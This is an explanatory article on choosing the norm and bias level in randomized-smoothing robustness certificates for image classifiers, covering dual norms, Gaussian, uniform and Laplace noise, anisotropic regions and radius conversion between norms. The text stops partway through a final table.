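# Choosing the norm and the bias level in smoothing-based robustness certificates

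## What are a threat model, a norm and a smoothing certificate?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It can be accurate on ordinary pictures and still give a wrong answer after a change too faint for a person to notice. A robustness certificate is a proof, for one classifier and one picture, that no change below a stated size can alter the answer. Randomized smoothing produces certificates by adding random noise to many copies of the picture, classifying each copy and taking a vote. The proof covers larger changes when the vote is more lopsided.

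A computer stores the picture as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet (a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes), has three brightness values at each pixel, or d = 150,528 numbers in total. Practitioners scale these numbers to lie between 0 and 1. We treat the whole picture as one vector x with d entries and, a little loosely, call each entry a pixel. The classifier computes a score gᵢ(x) for every class i and outputs the class with the highest score. With only two classes, a single score g(x) is enough, with positive values for one class and negative values for the other.

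An adversarial perturbation is a small vector δ that an attacker adds to an input x so that the classifier assigns x + δ to a different class. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces the standard illustration, a photograph of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon after faint noise is added.

### Threat models

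A threat model specifies what an attacker may do to an input. It defines which changes count as "small", and without that definition nothing can be proved about them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say a threat model should cover the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and they recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works.

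The attacker's knowledge hardly matters for a certificate, because the proof covers every perturbation δ within the limit, whether someone found it with full access to the network's weights or by luck. The part of the threat model that still matters is the limit, which for images usually has the form ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where the norm ‖·‖ measures the perturbation and the budget ε caps it. Carlini and colleagues call such threat models "highly limited", since real attackers need not respect them. They still think it useful to study them, because a classifier that fails against norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

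### Norms and dual norms

A norm turns a vector into a single number for its size. Three of them dominate the work on images:

- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²).
- The ℓ∞ norm, or infinity norm, is the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

For an image of three pixels, the perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0) has an ℓ1 norm of 0.07, an ℓ2 norm of 0.05 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.04. With a budget of ε = 0.045, this δ is allowed under the ℓ∞ norm but not under the other two, so a budget doesn't determine which perturbations are allowed unless the norm is also given.

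The two norms can differ much more on real images. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia give the inequality ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d ‖δ‖∞, and √d is about 388 for an ImageNet picture. A perturbation that changes every pixel by 0.01 therefore has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of 3.88. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 budget of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel by its full range of 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

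Each norm has a partner, the dual norm, which answers the question of how far a perturbation of limited size can push a score. The dual norm of a vector a is the largest inner product of a with any vector of norm at most 1:

‖a‖∗ = max { aᵀδ : ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 }.

It follows that aᵀδ never exceeds ‖a‖∗ · ‖δ‖. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) states that the dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. So ℓ2 is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other.

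To illustrate the pairs, let g(x) = aᵀx + b be a linear score with weights a = (2, −1, 2), and suppose that g(x) = 0.3 at the given picture. The attacker has to lower the score to zero.

| Norm that limits δ | Most damaging use of a budget ε | Largest drop in the score | ε needed to reach zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Spend all of it on one pixel with the largest weight | 2ε (the ℓ∞ norm of a) | 0.15 |
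| ℓ2 | Spread it over the pixels in proportion to their weights | 3ε (the ℓ2 norm of a) | 0.10 |
| ℓ∞ | Move every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight | 5ε (the ℓ1 norm of a) | 0.06 |

El Ghaoui's *Hyper-Textbook* states that, for the pair ℓ∞ and ℓ1, the vector of signs attains the maximum. The last row relies on this fact. The final column is |g(x)| / ‖a‖∗, the distance from the picture to the decision boundary in the chosen norm.

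### What a certificate does and does not establish

Those distances are already certificates. A one-line proof shows that no perturbation shorter than 0.10 in the ℓ2 norm can change the linear classifier's answer. A deep network has no such formula, and for years researchers usually judged a defended network by attacking it. Cohen and colleagues call defences that rest on this kind of evidence empirical. When one attack fails, a better one may still succeed. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), reports in its review of the field that one group of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another circumvented 13 published defences.

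Random testing is even weaker. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. An attacker who searches for the failure deliberately isn't limited by those odds.

A certified defence returns a prediction and a certified radius, which is a distance, in a stated norm, within which the prediction provably cannot change. Most certificates are conservative, so the true distance to the nearest change of class may be larger than the certified radius, and the method may fail to certify an image that is in fact safe. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A heavily trained network may be hard to fool even though there is no way to prove it, while a linear classifier can always be certified but may have a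 tiny radius.

A certificate also doesn't show that the classifier's answer is right. If the classifier is confidently wrong about x, the certificate proves only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Position*, where they criticise the habit of presenting certificates as security. Their example is a useless classifier that has a certificate everywhere because it gives the same class 75% of the vote on every possible input. They also note that a picture an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate. Its certified radius is then a lower bound on the distance back to a different, possibly correct, class.

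Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at ε, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which the certified radius is at least ε. If a classifier is right on 80 of 100 test pictures and 50 of those 80 have a radius of at least ε, its certified accuracy at ε is 50%. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst permitted perturbation. Accuracy under an actual attack is an upper bound, so the true value lies between the two.

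### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Randomized smoothing starts from any trained model, the base classifier, and builds a new classifier around it. For an input x, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier gives most often to noisy versions of x. Lecuyer and co-authors proposed the method as a provable defence in 2019, and Cohen and colleagues then proved the guarantee that has become standard. Their guarantee uses Gaussian noise, which adds to each pixel an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level.

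1. Make 100 noisy copies of x, classify each one, and take the most frequent class, A, as the candidate answer.
2. Make a fresh batch of 100,000 noisy copies, classify them all, and count the votes for A.
3. Compute from the count a lower bound p_A on the true probability that the base classifier gives A to a noisy copy. The bound allows for bad luck in the sampling and has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
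4. If p_A exceeds one half, return A together with a certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

The batches are separate because reusing the samples that picked the winning class would tend to overestimate that class's probability. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* and *RRISE*, both from 2026, try to reduce the computation needed for certification, but both still start from this sampling scheme. The first lists the computation that sampling requires as one of the method's two main limitations. *RRISE* uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard lower bound for a proportion, in the third step.

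The radius itself, in the ℓ2 norm, is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_B is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up class. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The four-step procedure simply sets p_B = 1 − p_A, as if every vote that A did not win had gone to a single rival, and the formula shrinks to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

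With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64. Estimating p_A from a sample reduces the radius a little, because the certificate uses a lower bound on p_A. If A wins 90,000 of 100,000 votes, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius about 0.63. If A wins 900 of 1,000, the bound falls to about 0.87 and the radius to about 0.55. Even if A wins all 100,000 votes, the lower bound is 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ.

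The formula comes from a worst case. When an attacker moves x by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ as well, and for a small δ the old cloud and the new one largely overlap. Consider all conceivable base classifiers that give A at least a share p_A of the votes at x. The one that loses the most votes when the cloud moves has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, and its share for A drops to

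Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 lowers the share from 0.90 to 0.75 at worst, and the share cannot fall to one half until the perturbation reaches length 0.64. These bounds hold whatever the network's architecture or the picture, because they depend only on the vote share and the size of the perturbation, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also notes. Smoothing could therefore certify ImageNet networks that were too large for other methods.

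The argument depends on counting every copy. Suppose a system discards nine in ten noisy copies, perhaps because the base classifier is unsure about them, and A wins 90% of the remaining votes. A's share of all the copies may be only 9%. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that putting A's share of the remaining votes into the usual formula can produce a false certificate. In their one-dimensional counterexample, the formula gives a radius of 0.19 at a point 0.1 from the decision boundary.

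The method requires a lot of computation and can reduce accuracy. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a graphics processor to certify each ImageNet picture, and *RRISE* puts the total for all 50,000 pictures at over 1,500 GPU-hours. A network trained only on clean pictures tends to do badly on noisy ones, so the base classifier usually needs training on noisy images. Even then, heavy noise destroys detail that training cannot recover. A larger σ increases the radius for any given vote but makes the vote harder to win.

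Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of test pictures and had a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, it had a certified accuracy of 12% at a radius of 3, but its ordinary accuracy fell to 44%. Later papers also report progress as higher certified accuracy at a given radius. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%, using a generative model to remove noise from the noisy copies before classification.

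Some versions of smoothing average the base classifier's scores over the noisy copies instead of counting votes. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the same radius formula holds with the two highest averages in place of p_A and p_B.

### Unbiased and biased noise

The Gaussian noise in this procedure has mean zero, so each copy is brighter in some pixels and darker in others, but the copies average out to x. Anderson and Sojoudi (2022), in *Certified Robustness via Locally Biased Randomized Smoothing*, call noise with mean zero unbiased and noise with any other mean biased. Biased noise shifts the picture by its mean, m, before classification, so the copies are centred on x + m. This use of "biased" is unrelated to the term's more familiar sense in machine learning, the unfair treatment of groups of people.

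Anderson and Sojoudi's method, locally biased smoothing, uses a shift m to move the decision boundary. The bias level α is the largest norm that m may have. For example, the shift m = (0.01, −0.01, 0.01) is within a bias level of 0.02 under the ℓ∞ norm, because its largest absolute entry is 0.01. Under the ℓ1 norm, the shift exceeds the same bias level, because the absolute values of its entries add up to 0.03. A value of α, like a value of ε, therefore has no meaning without a norm. Anderson and Sojoudi leave both the norm and the bias level to the user, and advise choosing the norm to suit the threat model.

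## How does the norm give the certified region its shape?

The perturbations that a certificate covers form a ball around the picture x in the chosen norm, and only the ℓ2 ball is round.

For a two-pixel image, the ℓ1 ball is a diamond (a square standing on one corner), the ℓ2 ball is a disc, and the ℓ∞ ball is a square with its sides parallel to the axes. With three pixels, they become an octahedron, a solid ball and a cube. At equal radii, the ℓ1 ball fits inside the ℓ2 ball, which fits inside the ℓ∞ ball.

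In d dimensions, the ℓ1 ball has 2d corners, one for each way to raise or lower a single pixel by the full radius. The ℓ∞ ball has 2ᵈ corners, one for each combination of raising or lowering every pixel by that amount.

### The distance to a linear boundary

For a linear score g(x) = aᵀx + b, the distance from x to the decision boundary is |g(x)| / ‖a‖∗, the formula behind the earlier three-pixel example. To prove it, suppose that g(x) > 0. A perturbation changes the score to

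g(x + δ) = g(x) + aᵀδ ≥ g(x) − ‖a‖∗ · ‖δ‖,

where the inequality follows from the definition of the dual norm. The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ < g(x) / ‖a‖∗, so no shorter perturbation can reach the boundary. The bound is also exact. Because the dual norm is a maximum, some vector u of norm 1 has aᵀu = ‖a‖∗, and moving from x by −u · g(x) / ‖a‖∗ lands on the boundary. With the signs reversed, the same argument covers negative scores.

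Suppose there are four pixels, with a = (3, −1, 1, 1) and g(x) = 1.2.

| Norm that measures δ | Dual norm of a | Radius | A shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ‖a‖₁ = 6 | 0.2 | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2) |
| ℓ2 | ‖a‖₂ = √12 ≈ 3.464 | 0.346 | (−0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) |
| ℓ1 | ‖a‖∞ = 3 | 0.4 | (−0.4, 0, 0, 0) |

Each of the three perturbations lowers the score by exactly 1.2.

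The norm enters through its dual because a and δ are different kinds of quantity. The perturbation δ is a displacement, while the weight vector a is a list of rates, each giving the change in score per unit change in one pixel. The certified radius is the radius at which a ball growing around x first touches the boundary. It depends on how far the score can fall per unit of radius, which the dual norm of a measures. Using the wrong norm produces a false certificate. Under an ℓ∞ threat model, dividing 1.2 by ‖a‖∞ instead of ‖a‖₁ gives 0.4, twice the true radius.

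The choice of norm matters more when the weights are spread more evenly. If only one weight were nonzero, the three dual norms would be equal, and so would the three radii. If all d weights had the same size, the ℓ∞ radius would be d times smaller than the ℓ1 radius, or 150,528 times smaller for an ImageNet picture.

Attackers use the same inequality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) applies it to a network's training loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. To a first approximation, a perturbation of norm ε can raise the loss by up to ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. Under ℓ∞, the perturbation that achieves this maximum moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign at that pixel. This is the fast gradient sign method, a standard one-step attack.

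### From linear scores to networks

The slope of a network's score varies with the input, so no single vector a describes it, and a Lipschitz constant replaces ‖a‖∗. A score g has Lipschitz constant L in a given norm if |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) point out in *ANCER* that a differentiable score satisfies this whenever the dual norm of its gradient never exceeds L. For a linear score, the gradient is a everywhere, so L is ‖a‖∗.

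The certificate then compares L with the margin, the gap between the top score and the runner-up. If every class score has constant L, the top score can fall at rate L while a rival rises at rate L. The gap closes at a rate of at most 2L, so the prediction cannot change within

R = margin / (2L).

With a margin of 0.6 and a Lipschitz constant L of 2, the certified radius is 0.6 / (2 · 2) = 0.15. Brau and colleagues bound all the scores at once, measuring both the input and the output in the ℓp norm. They divide the margin by L · 2^(1/q), where ℓq is the dual norm. This divisor is 2L for ℓ∞, √2 · L for ℓ2 and L for ℓ1.

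The argument holds in any norm, but it needs a value of L in that norm, and training a network doesn't provide a useful one. The easy estimate multiplies the constants of the layers. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, but the network may be far less steep than that everywhere, and the overestimate shrinks the certified radius accordingly. Zhao notes that bounds computed around the particular input can be sharper but take more work. The tutorial by Brau and colleagues covers another solution, which is to build the network from layers whose constant is at most 1 and train it for large margins.

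### How noise selects a norm

Randomized smoothing averages a network's scores over noise, which limits their slope. This limit depends only on the noise distribution, so it can be computed without analyzing the network. Eiras and colleagues therefore treat smoothing as a special case of the Lipschitz certificate. They choose the noise, then derive the Lipschitz constant of the smoothed scores in the norm of interest.

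For Gaussian noise, the calculation uses vote shares transformed by Φ⁻¹. Under the worst-case formula, A's transformed share can fall by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ, and Khilji and colleagues state the matching limit on how far a rival's transformed share can rise. The transformed shares therefore have Lipschitz constant 1/σ in the ℓ2 norm, and margin / (2L) becomes the standard ℓ2 radius. The ℓ2 norm appears because the Gaussian density depends only on a noise vector's Euclidean length, so it is the same in every direction.

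Uniform noise leads to ℓ1. Let the noise on each pixel be uniform between −λ and λ, so that the noisy copies fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. Moving the picture by δ moves the cube. The new cube fails to cover a fraction |δᵢ|/(2λ) of the old one because of the movement in pixel i, and at most the sum of these fractions, ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), overall. Class A cannot lose a larger share of the votes than that. It therefore keeps its majority while

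‖δ‖₁ < 2λ(p_A − ½).

Laplace noise has a density proportional to exp(−‖z‖₁/λ) at the noise vector z. By the triangle inequality, a shift by δ multiplies the density at any point by at most exp(‖δ‖₁/λ). The combined share of A's rivals starts at 1 − p_A or less and can grow by no more than this factor, so it stays below one half while

‖δ‖₁ < λ ln(1 / (2(1 − p_A))).

Gaussian noise gives an ℓ1 certificate too. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves a rule that covers all three distributions. It applies when the noise is independent across pixels and has the same symmetric, log-concave density on each. The ℓ1 radius is then the value that the noise on one pixel stays below with probability p_A. The radius depends on the noise on only one pixel because the worst ℓ1 attack puts the whole perturbation on a single pixel. The rule makes it easy to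 compare the distributions at equal strength, here a standard deviation of 1 on each pixel.

| Noise | ℓ1 radius at p_A = 0.6 | at p_A = 0.9 | at p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Laplace | 0.16 | 1.14 | 2.77 |
| Uniform | 0.35 | 1.39 | 1.70 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius when the vote is close, and Laplace noise does when the vote is nearly unanimous. The uniform radius cannot exceed √3 ≈ 1.73 here, even if A wins every vote. So a claim such as "uniform noise is for ℓ1" is about which noise does best on typical votes, and it has to be tested experimentally.

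### Computing a radius for other pairs

Yang and colleagues wanted a method that works for many combinations of noise and norm. They start from the rivals' share, 1 − p_A, and ask how fast it could possibly grow as the picture moves. Let s(p) be the greatest rate at which any set of noisy copies with probability p can gain probability, per unit of distance in the chosen norm. Gaining a small amount dp then takes a distance of at least dp/s(p). Adding up these distances until the rivals hold half the votes gives a certified radius:

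R = ∫ dp / s(p), taken from p = 1 − p_A to p = ½.

For uniform noise and an ℓ1 attacker, s(p) is constant at 1/(2λ), because each unit of movement uncovers the same share of the cube. The integral is 2λ(p_A − ½), as before. For Laplace noise, s(p) = p/λ for shares up to one half, so a small rival share grows slowly at first, and the integral gives the logarithm. Yang and colleagues call this the differential method. It often gives a short formula, but the radius can be smaller than the best possible one, because the worst set of copies may differ from one step to the next.

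Their alternative, the level set method, finds the exact worst case for a shift of a given size. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, shows that the worst set consists of the points where the density increases by the largest factor when the noise shifts. The method measures this set by slicing the distribution into surfaces of equal density (its level sets). This is practical only for very symmetric surfaces, such as spheres and cubes, and it usually produces a lookup table instead of a formula. The two methods give almost identical radii for inputs with as many dimensions as an image, where both apply.

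The formulas also show that the shape of the level sets can matter much more than how quickly the density falls away from the centre. Noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ) has cubical level sets, like uniform noise, but no sharp edge. Its ℓ1 radius is 2dλ(p_A − ½). When the noise is scaled to a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, this is close to 3.46(p_A − ½) for large d, which is the radius for uniform noise at the same scale.

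### The best noise shape for each norm

Which shape should the level sets have? Yang and colleagues begin with noise spread uniformly over some region S of volume 1. A small shift v uncovers a volume equal to the length of v times the size of the shadow that S casts along v. The attacker picks the shift that uncovers most, and the defender wants a shape for which even that shift uncovers little. With two pixels, the rates are easy to work out by hand:

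| Shape of area 1 | Area uncovered per unit of ℓ1 shift, at worst | Per unit of ℓ2 shift | Per unit of ℓ∞ shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | **1.00** | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Disc | 1.13 | **1.13** | 1.60 |
| Diamond | 1.41 | 1.41 | **1.41** |

In two dimensions, the best noise region is the ball of the dual norm, which is a square against ℓ1 perturbations, a disc against ℓ2 and a diamond against ℓ∞.

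The general answer comes from the physics of crystals. A crystal's surface energy depends on the direction each face points, and the Wulff crystal, which George Wulff proposed in 1901, is the shape that minimises the total surface energy for a given volume. For an attacker's ball B, averaging the absolute inner product |zᵀy| over the corners y of B gives a norm of the vector z. The Wulff crystal for B is the unit ball of the dual norm.

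Each corner y of the ℓ1 ball corresponds to a change in a single pixel, so the average of |⟨y, z⟩| over the corners is ‖z‖₁/d, and the Wulff crystal is a cube in any number of dimensions. The ℓ2 ball has no corners, so the average is taken over its whole surface, and the Wulff crystal is also a ball.

For the ℓ∞ ball, the shape of the crystal changes as d grows. The ball's corners are all the vectors of +1s and −1s, so the average is the typical size of a sum z₁ ± z₂ ± … ± z_d with random signs. With two pixels the crystal is a diamond, and with three it is a rhombic dodecahedron, a twelve-faced solid. In high dimension the randomly signed terms largely cancel, and the typical size of the sum is roughly proportional to the Euclidean length of z, so the crystal stays within a constant factor of a sphere. Yang and colleagues show that spherical noise gets closer to the optimum as d grows, while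 noise shaped like a cube or a high-dimensional diamond does not.

For an image, the best simple noise against an ℓ∞ attacker has round level sets, as Gaussian noise does, rather than level sets shaped like the ℓ∞ ball or its dual. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has d = 3,072. At p_A = 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.023 there, while the noise exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), whose level sets are cubes like the ℓ∞ ball, certifies about 0.0009. Even the Gaussian radius is small, because it is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d.

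The theorem behind these shapes compares only distributions whose level sets enclose equal volumes, and it ranks them only for inputs where the correct class barely wins the vote. It is therefore consistent with the earlier comparison, where Laplace noise overtakes uniform noise at p_A = 0.99. Because of these limits, Yang and colleagues tested the shapes on trained networks. On CIFAR-10, round noise did better against ℓ∞ perturbations than cubical or diamond-shaped noise. Against ℓ2 perturbations, several other round distributions came close to Gaussian noise but did not beat it.

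### Uniform against Laplace noise in ℓ1

The clearest practical gain was in ℓ1, where Laplace noise had been standard. Yang and colleagues trained networks at a range of noise levels and reported the highest certified accuracy at each radius.

| Certified accuracy at ℓ1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 18% |
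| ImageNet, Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 14% |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 25% |

Uniform noise performed best at every radius, even though the radius it can certify is capped. The cap grows with the noise level, so a defender who needs a larger radius can use stronger noise. The other cubical distributions that Yang and colleagues tried matched uniform noise but did not surpass it. Better training sometimes added a further gain as large as the gain from uniform noise. For example, stability training raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 4 from 25% to 39%.

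*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) soon broke these records, clearly outperforming earlier smoothing certificates on both datasets. It replaced added noise with "splitting" noise, which cuts the range of pixel values into random subdivisions. The cuts for different pixels need not be independent, so a single random number can set all of them. Since digital images have a limited set of brightness levels, only a small number of distinct cuts remain, and a computer can try them all. The certificate is therefore exact and needs no allowance for sampling error.

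### Regions that are not norm balls

A certified ball can extend only as far as the nearest decision boundary, even if the boundary is far away in almost every other direction. An anisotropic certificate covers a region that extends further in some directions than in others. The simplest way to get one is to add noise of different strengths to different pixels.

Suppose pixel i receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σᵢ. Divide every pixel's value by its own σᵢ, and the noise becomes the same in all directions, so the ordinary ℓ2 certificate applies in the rescaled picture. Undoing the rescaling stretches the ball into an ellipsoid:

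√( Σ (δᵢ/σᵢ)² ) < ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Eiras and colleagues derived this region, and a stretched ℓ1 ball for uniform noise, from their Lipschitz argument. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) used the change of variables to carry over any existing pair of noise and norm. Its theorem also allows the noise to have a nonzero mean, which does not affect the guarantee as long as it is the same at x and x + δ.

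With two pixels, σ₁ = 0.25, σ₂ = 1 and p_A = 0.9, the region is an ellipse that reaches 0.32 along one axis and 1.28 along the other. Equal noise of 0.5 on both pixels, with the same p_A, gives a disc of radius 0.64 and the same area. But the largest disc inside the ellipse has a radius of only 0.32, because the smallest σᵢ sets the ℓ2 radius. If the threat model is an ℓ2 ball, the ellipse gives a weaker certificate than the disc unless the lower noise on important pixels raises p_A enough to compensate.

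Papers on anisotropic certificates therefore often report volume, or a "proxy radius" that replaces the smallest σᵢ with the geometric mean of all the σᵢ. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023), which projects images onto fewer dimensions before classifying them, reports a median certified volume on CIFAR-10 that is 706 orders of magnitude above that of *ANCER*. Because volume compounds across 3,072 dimensions, this is a factor of only about 1.7 per dimension. That is a real gain, but volume alone gives no guarantee against an attacker who chooses the direction of the perturbation.

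To set the noise strengths, Hong and colleagues tried a fixed pattern, with less noise at the centre of the picture than at the edges, and a pattern learned from the whole training set. Both increased the proxy radius. Measured by the ordinary radius, the learned pattern helped a little and the fixed pattern did slightly worse than equal noise on CIFAR-10.

Choosing the noise strengths separately for each picture gives much better reported results. Eiras and colleagues search for the σᵢ that maximise the region's volume while keeping the best ordinary ball inside it. For networks trained with Cohen and colleagues' method, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 was 51% with one fixed noise strength, 62% with a single strength chosen for each picture, and 77% with a separate strength for every pixel.

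When the noise depends on the input, the usual proof no longer applies directly, because it compares the votes at x and x + δ under the same noise. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) shows that the noise level can vary very little between inputs, even when all pixels share one level. On CIFAR-10 with p_A = 0.999, if the level at a second point is below 95.3% of the level at x, this kind of proof cannot certify that point, however close it is. For ImageNet the threshold is 99.4%. The thresholds are this high because nearly all Gaussian noise vectors in high dimension have a length close to σ√d, so two slightly different noise levels produce sets of noisy copies that barely overlap. Súkeník and colleagues designed a noise level that varies slowly enough to be valid, but Anderson and colleagues report that it brought no notable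 improvement in certified accuracy.

*ANCER* restores the guarantee by storing every region it has certified and checking each new region against them, so that regions with different answers never overlap. The stored set grows with use, which slows each prediction, and the outcome can depend on the order in which images arrive. Eiras and colleagues made the system abstain in their experiments whenever two regions intersected, which happened rarely. Certifying an ImageNet image took 147 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for fixed noise. They recommend the method for offline uses where speed isn't critical.

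Ellipsoids that tilt away from the pixel axes need even more memory and computation. In *RANCER*, Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues use the curvature of the network's loss around the image to set the tilt. This requires a d × d matrix, which would have over 22 billion entries for an ImageNet image, and a harder test for overlapping regions. Their experiments don't go beyond CIFAR-10.

Hong and colleagues avoid the memory by computing the noise from the clean picture and keeping it fixed for all perturbed versions. They report 65% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 2.25, where the best earlier method reached 23%. No one could deploy the classifier they certify, because a deployed system receives x + δ without x and would have to compute the noise from the altered picture. The certificate also doesn't account for any weakness in the network that generates the noise. That network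 could classify the clean picture and output a mean that shifts every noisy copy toward the right class. The certified radius would then be large even if a tiny perturbation could fool the generator.

A region can also lose its round shape without any change to the noise. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) keeps ordinary Gaussian noise and estimates the gradient of the smoothed score as well as the vote share. Knowing the gradient rules out many of the worst-case classifiers that the standard proof must allow for. The resulting region is convex and symmetric around the gradient, reaching furthest in the direction of rising score and least in the opposite direction. The ℓ2 radius is the distance in that least favourable direction, so it improves only slightly, while the ℓ1 radius grows considerably. The method needs extra computation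 to estimate the gradient. Simple averaging would take a prohibitive number of samples, so Mohapatra and colleagues designed more efficient estimators.

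## What happens when the certificate and the attacker use different norms?

A certificate proves nothing about perturbations outside its region. An attacker limited by a different norm may be able to use such perturbations, and the classifier may or may not withstand them.

A certificate covers a threat if the attacker's ball fits inside the certified one. When the norms differ, comparing the two radii isn't enough to check this. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 ≈ 0.031 can change every pixel value by that amount. The resulting perturbation has ℓ2 length 1.74, which is far outside a certified ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, even though 0.5 is about sixteen times 8/255. Changing a single pixel value by 0.1 stays well inside the ℓ2 ball but exceeds the ℓ∞ limit, so neither ball contains the other.

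### How a radius converts from one norm to another

For any perturbation δ with d entries, four inequalities relate the three norms:

- ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂, because the largest squared entry is one term of the sum of squares.
- ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁, because squaring the sum of absolute values gives all the squares plus cross terms that cannot be negative.
- ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d ‖δ‖∞, because the sum of squares has d terms and none exceeds ‖δ‖∞².
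- ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d ‖δ‖₂, because ‖δ‖₁ is the inner product of the absolute changes with a vector of ones, whose ℓ2 length is √d, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

Together, the last two inequalities give ‖δ‖₁ ≤ d ‖δ‖∞. None of the constants can be improved, because changing a single pixel makes the three norms equal, and changing every pixel by the same amount attains the factors √d and d.

The inequalities determine how far a certificate of radius r reaches in each norm:

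| Norm of the certificate | ℓ1 budget covered | ℓ2 budget covered | ℓ∞ budget covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | r | r/√d | r/d |
| ℓ2 | r | r | r/√d |
| ℓ∞ | r | r | r |

An ℓ∞ certificate also holds against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attackers with the same radius, and an ℓ2 certificate holds against ℓ1 attackers. The radius shrinks in the opposite direction. Cullen and colleagues prove that, in general, moving from an ℓp certificate to an ℓq attacker with q > p multiplies the radius by d^(1/q − 1/p), where d is the input dimension.

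An ℓ∞ certificate with radius 8/255 also guarantees robustness within the same ℓ2 radius, about 0.031, but this is much smaller than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

A converted radius is valid but may be much smaller than the true one. The earlier four-pixel linear score, with weights (3, −1, 1, 1), had true radii of 0.2 in ℓ∞, 0.346 in ℓ2 and 0.4 in ℓ1. Converting the ℓ2 radius to ℓ∞ gives 0.346/√4 = 0.173, and converting the ℓ1 radius gives only 0.4/4 = 0.1. How much the radius shrinks depends on the weights. If all of them had the same size, the conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ would be exact. If only one were nonzero, the true radii would be equal, so the converted radius would be too small by a factor of √d.

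### The ℓ2 radius that covers an ℓ∞ budget

The conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ matters most in practice, because Gaussian smoothing certifies in ℓ2 while many threat models for images use ℓ∞. To cover an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the certificate needs an ℓ2 radius of ε√d, where d is the input dimension.

| ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 radius needed on CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | On ImageNet (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
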